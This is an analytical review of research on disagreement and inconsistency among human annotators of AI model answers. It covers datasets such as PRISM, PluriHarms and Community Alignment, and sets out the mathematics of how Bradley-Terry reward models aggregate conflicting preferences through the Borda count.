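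The three equivalent pairs are a better test of whether wording affects scores. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these comparisons, and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. It is debatable whether even these two prompts are equivalent. The one researcher who coded the pairs judged that they were, but annotators gave the first prompt 80 on average and the second 65, so as a group they saw a difference.

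In PRISM, 20% of all pairs were inconsistent, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of her pairs. Both can be true if annotators with few pairs contradict themselves more often. Suppose two annotators each have two pairs and are inconsistent on one of them, while a third has 16 pairs and is inconsistent on two. The pooled rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%, and the median annotator's rate is 50%.

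More likely, the two figures describe different sets of pairs. As a robustness check, Ghafouri and colleagues also examined a pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs and found 55% of them inconsistent, close to the median of 56%. The average score gap of 23.7 points that they report beside the 20% figure also supports this explanation. If that average described the 683 pairs, the 136 inconsistent ones would have to differ by at least 63 points on average, even if every other pair differed by 14.

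If the median does come from the larger pool, it reveals little about reliability, because most pairs in that pool probably have the same prompt but different answers. An annotator can consistently score a good answer 80 and a poor one 40. PRISM showed people up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, so one conversation can yield six such pairs, and its 8,011 conversations could yield about 48,000.

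### Forty-four exact repeats

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the smaller PRISM set, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In 44 of those 65, the answers came from the same model, and the scores still differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified each pair by hand, considering content type, answer quality, score pattern, whether criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it.

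| Type | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | An annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54. |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A model merely repeated the user's words, and received 47 and 1. |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A model agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and received 63 and 85. |

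With 44 pairs, the margin of error around 57% is about 15 percentage points. The pairs are also not fully independent, since the three scores for "Hello" make three pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent responses, because they classified only inconsistent pairs.

The larger problem is that the classification depends mainly on the content and hardly at all on the annotator's behaviour. Scores differed by an average of 37 points for non-attitudes and 33 for constructed preferences, so the size of the gap does not distinguish them. Ghafouri and colleagues labelled a pair a non-attitude when the answer was clearly good or bad and they could not think of a reason for its score to vary. They attribute one accurate explanation of geocaching rules receiving scores of 89 and 15 to the absence of a preference, but a slip of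 the slider could produce the same scores. They cite the strong link between content and category as support for their taxonomy, but they had used the content to assign the categories.

In some of the repeats, the annotator may have rated both copies at the same time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed people two answers from the same model side by side, and these can be identical. In one of the 44 pairs, the model replies to a thank-you by mentioning its tips on investing the user's money. A reply that specific is unlikely to have appeared word for word in two separate conversations, so the annotator probably saw both copies together. She may have assumed that they differed, or felt that she had to favour one. If so, her scores of 100 and 50 reflect how she handled an odd task and can't be used to tell whether her opinion changed between occasions.

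### Inconsistent annotators and harm verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. No PluriHarms annotator scored a prompt twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency another way. They grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this variance by the variance expected from a random selection of that annotator's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's scores vary about as much within the theme as in general. Most annotators' ratios averaged below 1.

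A high ratio can reflect differences between prompts rather than an annotator contradicting herself. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to run from benign to clearly harmful prompts, so prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. An annotator who gives 20 to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and 90 to a request for methods has a higher variance in that theme than one who gives both 90, but she may be judging more carefully.

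Annotators with above-median ratios gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the rest, and an annotator's ratio and average harm score had a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. But strict annotators might look consistent because their scores cannot rise above 100. Dividing by each annotator's own variance guards against the simplest form of this ceiling effect, since someone who scores everything near 100 also has a low overall variance, but it does not remove the effect within themes.

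Suppose a lenient annotator gives five prompts on a grave theme 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and five on a mild theme 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Her ratio is 0.38 for both themes. A strict annotator sees the same differences but scores every prompt 40 points higher, up to the limit of 100. Her grave-theme scores are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, and her ratio for that theme is only 0.17. Her ratio for the mild theme is 0.53, because the ceiling reduces her overall variance. The ceiling could therefore produce some of the correlation if most of the themes in the analysis are grave. Exact repeats of prompts that score in the middle of the scale would be a cleaner test.

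The 18.6% figure seems to be a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and counted scores above 50 as a verdict of harmful. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Dropping the less consistent half changes only 17 verdicts, or 11%. Dropping a random half would probably change some verdicts too, because Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of the prompts to fall near the middle of their harm scale, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not report that comparison.

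They did not train a reward model either, so they did not test whether filtering would improve one. Earlier work on translation suggests that the best filter depends on the kind of label. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), removing raters who often contradicted themselves helped with scores on a five-point scale. For choices between two translations, which are closer to preference labels, removing the items with the most variable ratings worked best.

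### Averaging, inattention and cost

Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the defence of current practice that inconsistencies average out when developers collect enough labels. They argue that averaging removes only random errors, while the inconsistency they found leans towards permissive harm verdicts. The problems with their ratio weaken this evidence, but the reactor prompts support the general point. About 90 people scored both prompts, and the averages still differed by 15 points. If the wording caused that gap, adding similar annotators would not remove it.

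A more technical version of this defence is that developers can extend the Bradley-Terry model, for instance with a reliability parameter for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such extensions could help but argue that they would treat different problems alike. A developer should discard a score from someone without an opinion, because it contains no information about values, but a score that depends on the wording may still be informative if the wording stays fixed.

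Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently. Their equivalent pairs offer some support. Only 5% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 22% for a pair about finding security flaws in an app and 24% for the reactor pair. People who clicked at random would have produced large gaps on all three. The argument is weaker for PRISM, because 18 of the 25 supposed non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, which a bored annotator is especially likely to skim.

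Repeating items also adds a little to the cost. At 50 cents per judgement, repeating 5% of a 10,000-judgement project adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that annotators don't remember their first answers. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20 repeats, the margin of error around a consistency of 70% is about 20 percentage points, so a check this small can identify only the most inconsistent annotators.

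### Differing readings of one criterion

Consistency checks cannot detect an annotator who always applies a criterion in an unintended way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each could score every repeated item identically and also pass a test with reworded instructions. Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning the same question measures different things in different people. In the sleep example, the 40% who always choose the short answer might prefer brevity, or they might have interpreted the guideline as a request for it.

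Researchers can look for such differences with differential item functioning analysis, which test designers use to find questions that work differently for different groups. They match people from two groups who have similar overall scores, then look for items on which they still differ. Suppose two groups of annotators give the same average score for helpfulness across 50 answers. If one group consistently scores comforting answers higher and step-by-step plans lower, the two groups may be reading "helpful" differently. The method needs many items per criterion, and it finds differences only between the groups a researcher thinks to compare. It would miss two readings that were equally common in both groups.

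The statistics also can't show whether people understand the word differently or want different things from an answer. To find out, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend cognitive interviews, in which researchers ask 10 to 20 annotators how they interpret the criteria and reach their judgements. They include these interviews only in the most thorough version of their checks, which adds at least 50% to the cost of annotation.

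The distinction matters because Ghafouri and colleagues prescribe a different remedy for each cause. The developer should rewrite the guideline if annotators read "helpful" differently, but may need models that adapt to individual users if the annotators' values differ. As with the rule about "brotherhood", the two causes can overlap, since an annotator may read "helpful" as "supportive" because she thinks people need support.

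## Surveys of people with different backgrounds and training

Annotators may have learned their values from their country, their generation or their profession. If so, a developer could predict much of the disagreement in its labels from the annotators' backgrounds, and could choose annotators who resemble the people its model will serve. Several research teams have tested how well background and training predict people's judgements of model answers.

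### From PRISM to Community Alignment

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for PRISM, the dataset in which some participants scored the same answer twice. Participants wrote their own prompts, and each was the only person to judge the answers to them. If people in two countries score answers differently, they may have different values or may have asked about different things.

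DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, avoids this problem because several people rated the same conversations, although only for safety. According to a summary in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), the raters often disagreed, and demographic factors systematically predicted the disagreement.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a Meta dataset that extends the shared-prompt design to general preferences. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English, versus 1% in PRISM. At least ten annotators judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations, versus six in PRISM. Researchers can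 therefore compare different people's choices on the same prompt and follow one person's choices across many prompts.

The same team also surveyed 15,000 people, nationally representative of the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta model. Most sets of answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study: traditional to secular-rational values, or survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Zhang, Milli and colleagues illustrate the first dimension with a user struggling with a loss, where some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one.

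Preferences on these dimensions varied little between countries and widely within each one. The small differences between countries are fairly reliable, because averages over so many people are stable, but the wide variation within countries is less certain, because each person's score rests on few choices. Each participant's score was the average of their choices, with a traditional answer counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular one as 1. If the prompts were evenly split between the two dimensions, participants saw about seven for each. Even if everyone had chosen at random among the three answers, about a quarter of participants would have scored below 0.3 or above 0.7, and the scores would have peaked at "balanced", as they did in the survey. Some of the variation within countries must therefore be chance. A better test would be whether participants' scores on half of their prompts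 predict their scores on the other half.

Feedback can only reveal disagreement about the answers people are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values in one go raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The Community Alignment dataset uses this method, so it captures conflicts that earlier datasets could not. For the same reason, it probably overstates how often people disagree about the answers models usually give.

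### Differences between groups and within them

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B, an uncensored 2023 model. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About three people rated each answer.

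They gave different ratings in 85% of cases, but this includes differences of a single point. If three people all thought an answer was toxic and each tossed a coin to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", their ratings would differ 75% of the time.

The table lists the statistically significant group differences from the regressions in the paper's extended version (2025). The last column converts each odds ratio into a percentage, assuming that half of the comparison group agrees with the statement.

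| Group | Compared with | Statement about the answer | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 50% of the comparison group does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | It is toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | It is stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | It is sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | It is emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | It is sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
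| Black participants | White participants | It is emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | It is helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

In the first row, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating are 18% lower. Ali and colleagues report this as men finding the answers "18% less toxic", but in the example it amounts to five percentage points. Country made no significant difference on any of the five scales. This fits the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, although the United States and Germany are fairly similar societies.

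These differences are probably real, since chance would rarely produce seven results this strong among the 70 that the researchers tested. But they explain little of the disagreement between individuals. If a woman and a man were picked at random from the first row and judged independently, only the woman would call the answer toxic 27.5% of the time, and only the man would do so 22.5% of the time. Agreement within groups was also low. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 for both women and men, and it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. If gender or politics accounted for most of the disagreement, people of the same gender or politics would agree much more.

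### Training on different versions of the ratings

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models on the ratings using direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to score the trained models' answers.

The choice of raters had a modest effect. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the models' emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6.

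Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, so their ratings probably changed the models less. GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may also be closer to the White participants' standard, which would explain part of the higher score. The result therefore does not mean that Black participants gave worse feedback.

The method of handling disagreement had a larger effect. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untrained models. Averaging the ratings for each answer lowered it by 22.9 points, majority voting by 15.8, and using only the first person's rating by 14.6. Training only on answers with unanimous ratings lowered it by 3.9 points.

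Keeping every rating was thus 53% more effective than majority voting, which Ali and colleagues take as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, which makes this doubtful because averaging can hide disagreement. If one person strongly agrees that an answer is toxic and another strongly disagrees, their average is neutral. Majority voting may do worse because it loses information about degree, such as whether an answer is mildly or extremely toxic.

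The amount of data may also have affected the results. The full dataset has 5,475 toxicity ratings. Keeping one rating per answer leaves 1,761, and only about 260 answers have unanimous ratings. Unless the researchers trained on equal amounts of data, the poor result for unanimous ratings may mostly reflect the small dataset.

The comparison of rating scales needs similar caution. Five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points, three-point ratings by 22.5 and binary ratings by 19.8, so the five-point scale was 22% more effective than the binary one. But participants used only the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their ratings afterwards, dropping the neutral ones to make the binary version. The comparison therefore shows the effect of discarding detail, and people who were asked a yes-or-no question might have answered differently.

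All of these experiments measure success by GPT-4o-mini's scores. Two human experts agreed with those scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but nobody asked the original participants which of the trained models they preferred. A fall in average toxicity therefore can't show that a model serves the people whose ratings were in the minority.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Experts might agree with each other more than other raters do, because they share training and professional standards. Jafari and colleagues tested this with three certified psychiatrists, who each rated 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used five-point scales for eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together, rating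 practice examples and discussing their differences.

Their agreement was still poor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The raters disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about those that risked punishing ADHD behaviour, but the average deviation differed by only 0.14 of a point.

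Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as one psychiatrist scoring an answer high when the others scored it low, but a simpler explanation is that one of them, Rater C, was much stricter throughout. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%) and averaged 2.1, while Rater A averaged 3.8. Among the answers that Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave a 2 to 96%, which is close to Rater C's overall rate.

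A constant difference in strictness matters less for preference labels. Suppose one psychiatrist rates three answers 4, 4 and 5, and another rates them 2, 2 and 3. Their ratings never match, but both would choose the third answer over either of the others. The intraclass correlation used here counts differences in strictness as disagreement, so it probably overstates how often the psychiatrists would have chosen different answers from a pair. But strictness matters a great deal when a developer uses ratings to decide whether an answer is safe enough to show.

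In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold answer could drive people away. Rater C emphasised cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A required only that the answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

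Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to these professional frameworks and doubt that more calibration would remove it. An explicit rule about disclaimers might well have brought the ratings for boundaries closer together, but whoever wrote it would have had to decide which psychiatrist was right.

The evidence that each psychiatrist followed one coherent framework is weaker. Jafari and colleagues argue that Rater C saw the answers as less adequate and more harmful, since Rater C gave the highest scores for severity (4.73) and likelihood of harm (4.78). This assumes that a high score means more harm, but they describe 5 as the best score on every factor. If a high score did mean more harm, even the safety-minded Rater A would have averaged at least 4 out of 5 for severity, which is implausible for ordinary answers from these models. More likely, Rater C was the strictest about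 disclaimers and the least worried about harm.

Some of the conflict may also come from missing information about the user. Rater B said they had to imagine who would receive each answer, and that a colleague might imagine someone else. With only three psychiatrists, who each rated every answer once, the study can't separate these causes or show how consistent each person was. It does show that shared training, a detailed rubric and a calibration session don't guarantee agreement. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average rating more stable, but the average would still depend on which priorities were common among those the developer hired.

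### Does "hidden consensus" exceed chance?

People may disagree about which answer is best while finding several of them acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that this is common in culturally diverse societies, and that choosing a single winner discards valid answers. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

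Chua and colleagues used data from 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged each prompt and could mark any number of its three answers as acceptable. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more participants accepted each of at least two answers. The researchers interpret this as a sign that cultural, historical and practical points of view coexist.

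A short calculation shows how much of this to expect by chance. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, a rate p of 0.649. Suppose that they accepted every answer with this probability, regardless of its content and of one another. The chance that at least two of three participants accept a given answer is

3p² − 2p³ = 0.717.

The same formula then gives the chance that at least two of the three answers reach this majority:

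3(0.717)² − 2(0.717)³ = 0.805.

Chance alone would therefore produce about 86 such prompts, and Chua and colleagues found 85. In their stricter test, all three participants accepted two or more answers on 23 prompts, which is also close to the roughly 20 expected by chance.

The researchers also checked whether participants who accepted many answers were being indiscriminate. These participants' choices had majority support about as often as other people's (the correlation between the number of answers accepted and the rate of majority support was −0.09). But accepting answers at random would also give a correlation near zero, because the other participants' decisions would not depend on how many answers a person had accepted.

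Participants justified each decision in writing, and some of their reasons are specific, which suggests that they did not accept answers at random. In one case, they accepted an answer because it treated a village proverb as a gentle cultural invitation instead of an insult. But the 79% figure would be about the same with or without shared cultural viewpoints. To find such viewpoints, researchers would have to show that people who share a background tend to accept the same answers. That would take many more than 20 participants, with several from each background judging every prompt.

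The study does support a simpler criticism of preference labels, that they don't show whether a rejected answer was also acceptable. Participants accepted more than one answer 70% of the time, and forcing them to pick one would have lost that information.

### Choosing annotators to represent principals

These surveys can show when a group of annotators differs from the principals it represents. For example, the results from Ali and colleagues suggest that a team of mostly young men will tend to report less toxicity and more helpfulness than a broader group would. But people of the same age or gender also differ widely from each other, so it is risky to let a few of them represent the rest.

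Whether a developer needs a representative group depends on what the labels are for. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between prescriptive projects, which give annotators one detailed standard to apply, and descriptive projects, which invite them to use their own. A developer enforcing a fixed safety policy mainly needs annotators who can follow it, and can treat disagreement as error. To learn what users prefer, a developer needs annotators who resemble those users, and should treat disagreement among them as a finding. Some projects confuse the two approaches. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues cite a paper in which Ziegler and colleagues call the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, consider averaging away the noise.

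Even a perfectly representative survey could not determine whose views should count. Psychiatrists, patients and caregivers could all claim a say in how a mental health chatbot responds. A survey can measure how their preferences differ, and mathematical rules can combine those preferences, but somebody must first decide which groups to include and how much weight each deserves.

A difference in ratings between groups does not show what criteria they used, or whether their criteria differed at all. In the study by Ali and colleagues, participants aged 51 to 60 rated answers as less helpful than the youngest adults did. They may have wanted more detail or less, or they may have used the scale more strictly. A developer who responded by making the answers longer could make them worse for that age group.

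## What mathematics says a reward model can recover from conflicting labels

Studies of real annotators are limited to small panels and budgets. A theorem can instead assume that the developer has unlimited labels and establish which scores the reward model would learn from them. If those scores still lack some information, collecting more labels of the same kind will not supply it.

### Why scores follow the Borda count

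Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry scores fitted to pooled labels follow the Borda count. Their theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from a finite set of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. The result also holds if the developer adds the usual squared penalty on large scores.

Without that penalty, the argument is short. Write p(a, c) for the share of labels that prefer a to c, and r(a) for the fitted score of a. At the lowest point of the loss, the slope is zero for every score, which gives

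Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over the other answers c. The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for a if it meets every rival once, and the right side is the number it actually gets. A higher-scored answer has more predicted wins, so it must have more actual wins too. Dividing the wins by the number of rivals gives the Borda count.

The fit therefore matches each answer's total wins, but it can be wrong about any particular pair.

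### A third answer can reverse the result

The sleep example shows how wrong it can be. Suppose the example had a third answer, C, that only tells the user to go to bed earlier. The 60% of annotators who judge by completeness rank the answers A, B, C. The 40% who judge by brevity rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
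| A (complete) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B (short) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C (short and poor) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that only 42% prefer A to B and that 78% prefer A to C, when the true share is 60% in both cases. These errors cancel, so A's total across the two comparisons matches the data. A would win if C were removed, even though nobody ranks C first and comparisons with C do not show whether people prefer A or B.

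The ranking also depends on how often C appears. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to answers that appear at different rates. The scores then rank each answer by its chance of beating a randomly sampled one. In the sleep example, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. That share depends on how often the model that wrote the answers produces poor one-liners, which has nothing to do with what users want.

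Shirali and colleagues tested how easily this happens with more realistic numbers. They took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much each political group favoured each option, and calculated Borda counts under different sampling rates. Changing the rates could reorder the options in 306 questions (20%) and change the top option in 136 (9%). In half of the questions where the order could change, shifting 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough. The comparisons were simulated, and everyone in a political group had the same values, so these figures do not measure how often the problem occurs in real preference data.

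A developer could avoid this reversal with a different voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that if a model predicts the share p(a, c) for every pair, the developer can apply other rules to those shares. Copeland's rule, for example, scores each answer by the number of rivals it beats by majority minus the number that beat it, so it would choose A. But pooled comparisons do not support rules that depend on which answer most people rank first, because different sets of rankings can produce the same pairwise shares.

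### Compromises that suit nobody

Pooled labels can also favour an answer that no annotator would choose. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated two people comparing coffees at random temperatures. One liked iced coffee and the other hot coffee, and the 32,768 labels did not record who made them. The model trained on these labels favoured lukewarm coffee, because each person prefers it to the other's favourite and so it wins comparisons in both people's labels.

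The hot-coffee drinker supplied 60% of the labels. If both people always pick the coffee closer to their favourite temperature, the Borda count is about 0.8 at the hot favourite, 0.75 halfway between the two favourites, and 0.7 at the iced one. Hot coffee scores highest, but only by a little. The model served each temperature with a probability that rose with its score, so it spread its coffees across the whole range. A model trained only to maximise the score would serve hot coffee every time, even though the other person prefers iced.

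Dumoulin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a small language model and two simulated annotators, one who liked sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and one who liked sentences of 30 to 50. A model trained on their pooled labels wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model trained on either annotator's labels alone. When the labels came from one simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the trained model wrote both kinds. The researchers had separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who made each label, but the same method failed on the language model.

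Shirali and colleagues describe a similar case with summaries, in which three types of user are equally common. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short one at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium one at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33 and medium ones only 1, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count.

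But if users choose by a Bradley-Terry model, the fitted scores differ by only about 0.013. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and a starting model that writes all three lengths equally often, the trained model would write medium summaries 14% more often than long ones. Users lose out mainly because the fitted scores underweight strong preferences. A model trained on the average values, with the same penalty, would write long and short summaries about 28 times as often as medium ones.

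### Labels do not reveal how much is at stake

The same loss matters more in the earlier example of the imaginary college adviser. Suppose that reading about the Pell Grant is worth −1 unit to 80% of students, because it takes the place of something more useful to them, and 10 units to the other 20%. On average, students gain 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units. If each student always picks the answer that is better for them, 80% of labels favor the answer without the grant information, and the answer with it gets a fitted score of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, relative to the other answer.

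If the benefit falls to 2, the average becomes −0.4, so including the information does more harm than good. But every student still makes the same choice, and the score is still −1.39. Because the labels are identical in both cases, a developer could not work out from them which case is real, whatever method of analysis they used.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. However many comparisons an algorithm is given, there is some population for which it ranks answers differently from their average value. They also give an example in which, for every pair of answers, most people prefer the one with the higher average value, but the Borda count still puts the second-best answer first, much as in the sleep example.

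Shirali and colleagues imagine an answer that 90% of users slightly prefer and 10% find deeply offensive. The reward model scores this answer higher than the alternative, even though its average value across users is lower.

People sometimes pick the answer that is worse for them, and how often they do so gives some information about how much they care. Suppose the students choose by a Bradley-Terry model, with the numbers above as score gaps. A student who loses 1 would still pick the grant information 27% of the time, one who gains 2 would pick it 88% of the time, and one who gains 10 would almost always pick it. The share of labels in favour is then about 39% when the benefit is 2 and 42% when it is 10.

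A developer who saw 42% still could not conclude that the benefit was 10. If the information harmed most students by 0.85 instead of 1 and the benefit was only 2, the share would also be about 42%, but the average would be −0.28. Shirali and colleagues prove that such ambiguity is unavoidable for any model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with values. In one of their proofs, 99% of the population becomes indifferent and the values of the remaining 1% are multiplied by 100. The average stays the same, but nearly all labels become coin tosses. More extreme numbers bring the labels arbitrarily close to pure noise, so no fixed number of labels is always enough.

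### Is average value the right target?

In these results, a reward model fails if it misses the average, but that standard is debatable. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme values than the average does. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

Shirali and colleagues defend the average on technical grounds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even perfect data determine only the differences between a type's values. Adding 100 to all of one type's values changes none of its choices but can change which type is worst off, so a rule that helps the worst-off type would depend on information missing from the data. They show that only a weighted sum of the types' values avoids this, and they weight all users equally. They accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged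 people more weight.

This defence also assumes that people who choose more consistently care more. In the Bradley-Terry model, a large score gap means only that a person picks one answer nearly every time. Someone who always chooses the shorter answer may care strongly about brevity, or may find length easy to judge. An anxious student might care a great deal about the grant but choose inconsistently because they misread the answers. Averaging several people's scores treats these differences in consistency as differences in need.

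Asking people to rate answers would remove the need to infer the strength of their preferences from their choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted by least squares to everyone's true values learns the average. But people would have to report those values on a common scale, and the three psychiatrists did not manage this even after a calibration session.

### When pooling does no harm

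Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which pooled labels do rank answers by average value. Each answer's value is its average plus a deviation that depends on the hidden context. The deviations must be independent across answers, have the same distribution for every answer, and be able to come arbitrarily close to each other. The last requirement rules out some unusual distributions but not the normal or uniform ones.

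Momentary wavering can meet this condition if the value an annotator gives each answer drifts independently and by similar amounts. Random misclicks are also fairly harmless. If annotators click the wrong answer equally often on every pair, all the shares move towards 50% by the same proportion, and the Borda order stays the same.

Differing criteria break the condition because they shift the values of many answers together, such as all the short ones. An underspecified prompt does the same when annotators picture different users. In the grant example, the deviations do not even have the same distribution, because the value of the grant information varies greatly between students while the value of the alternative is the same for everyone.

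Even if two answers' values are distributed identically around their averages, the answer with the higher average may not get the higher score. Suppose three equally common groups value answer A at 1, 2 and 0, and answer B at 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1. The values have the same spread around their averages, and B's average is higher, at 1.1 against 1. But two of the three groups prefer A, so A gets the higher score. The deviations are not independent, because the group that gives B its highest value gives A its lowest.

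### An incentive to misreport

Annotators who understand how their labels will be combined may have a reason to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this as a known weakness of the Borda count, citing 1998 work by Michael Dummett. In the sleep example, the annotators who favour completeness want A to win, but their honest labels help B because they prefer B to C. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6. A would win even if only slightly more than a third of them lied.

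Contractors have little reason to give false labels deliberately, since they rarely use the model they help to train and may lose work if their labels look wrong. Users whose feedback trains a product they rely on have a more realistic incentive, particularly if they can coordinate. A developer could mistake their false labels for careless ones, because preferring a poor answer to a good one looks like an error.

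### What a single score cannot fit

The cost of pooling also appears in the training loss. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, consider K groups of annotators, each following its own Bradley-Terry model and each supplying at least a share ρ of the labels on every prompt. They state that the loss of any single Bradley-Terry model is at least

2ρK × V + H,

where V is the variance between the groups' average choice probabilities and H is an entropy, a measure of randomness. For the original pair of sleep answers, K is 2 and ρ is 0.4. One group always chooses A and the other never does, so V is 0.25 and the first term is 0.4. (H must count only randomness within each group for the bound to hold, and here there is none.) The actual minimum loss is 0.67, so the bound is correct but loose.

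The error that Shen and colleagues call irreducible is so only for a model that is not given the group each label came from. With only A and B, the usual gap of 0.41 already fits the labels, so a more flexible model could not do better without information about the annotators.

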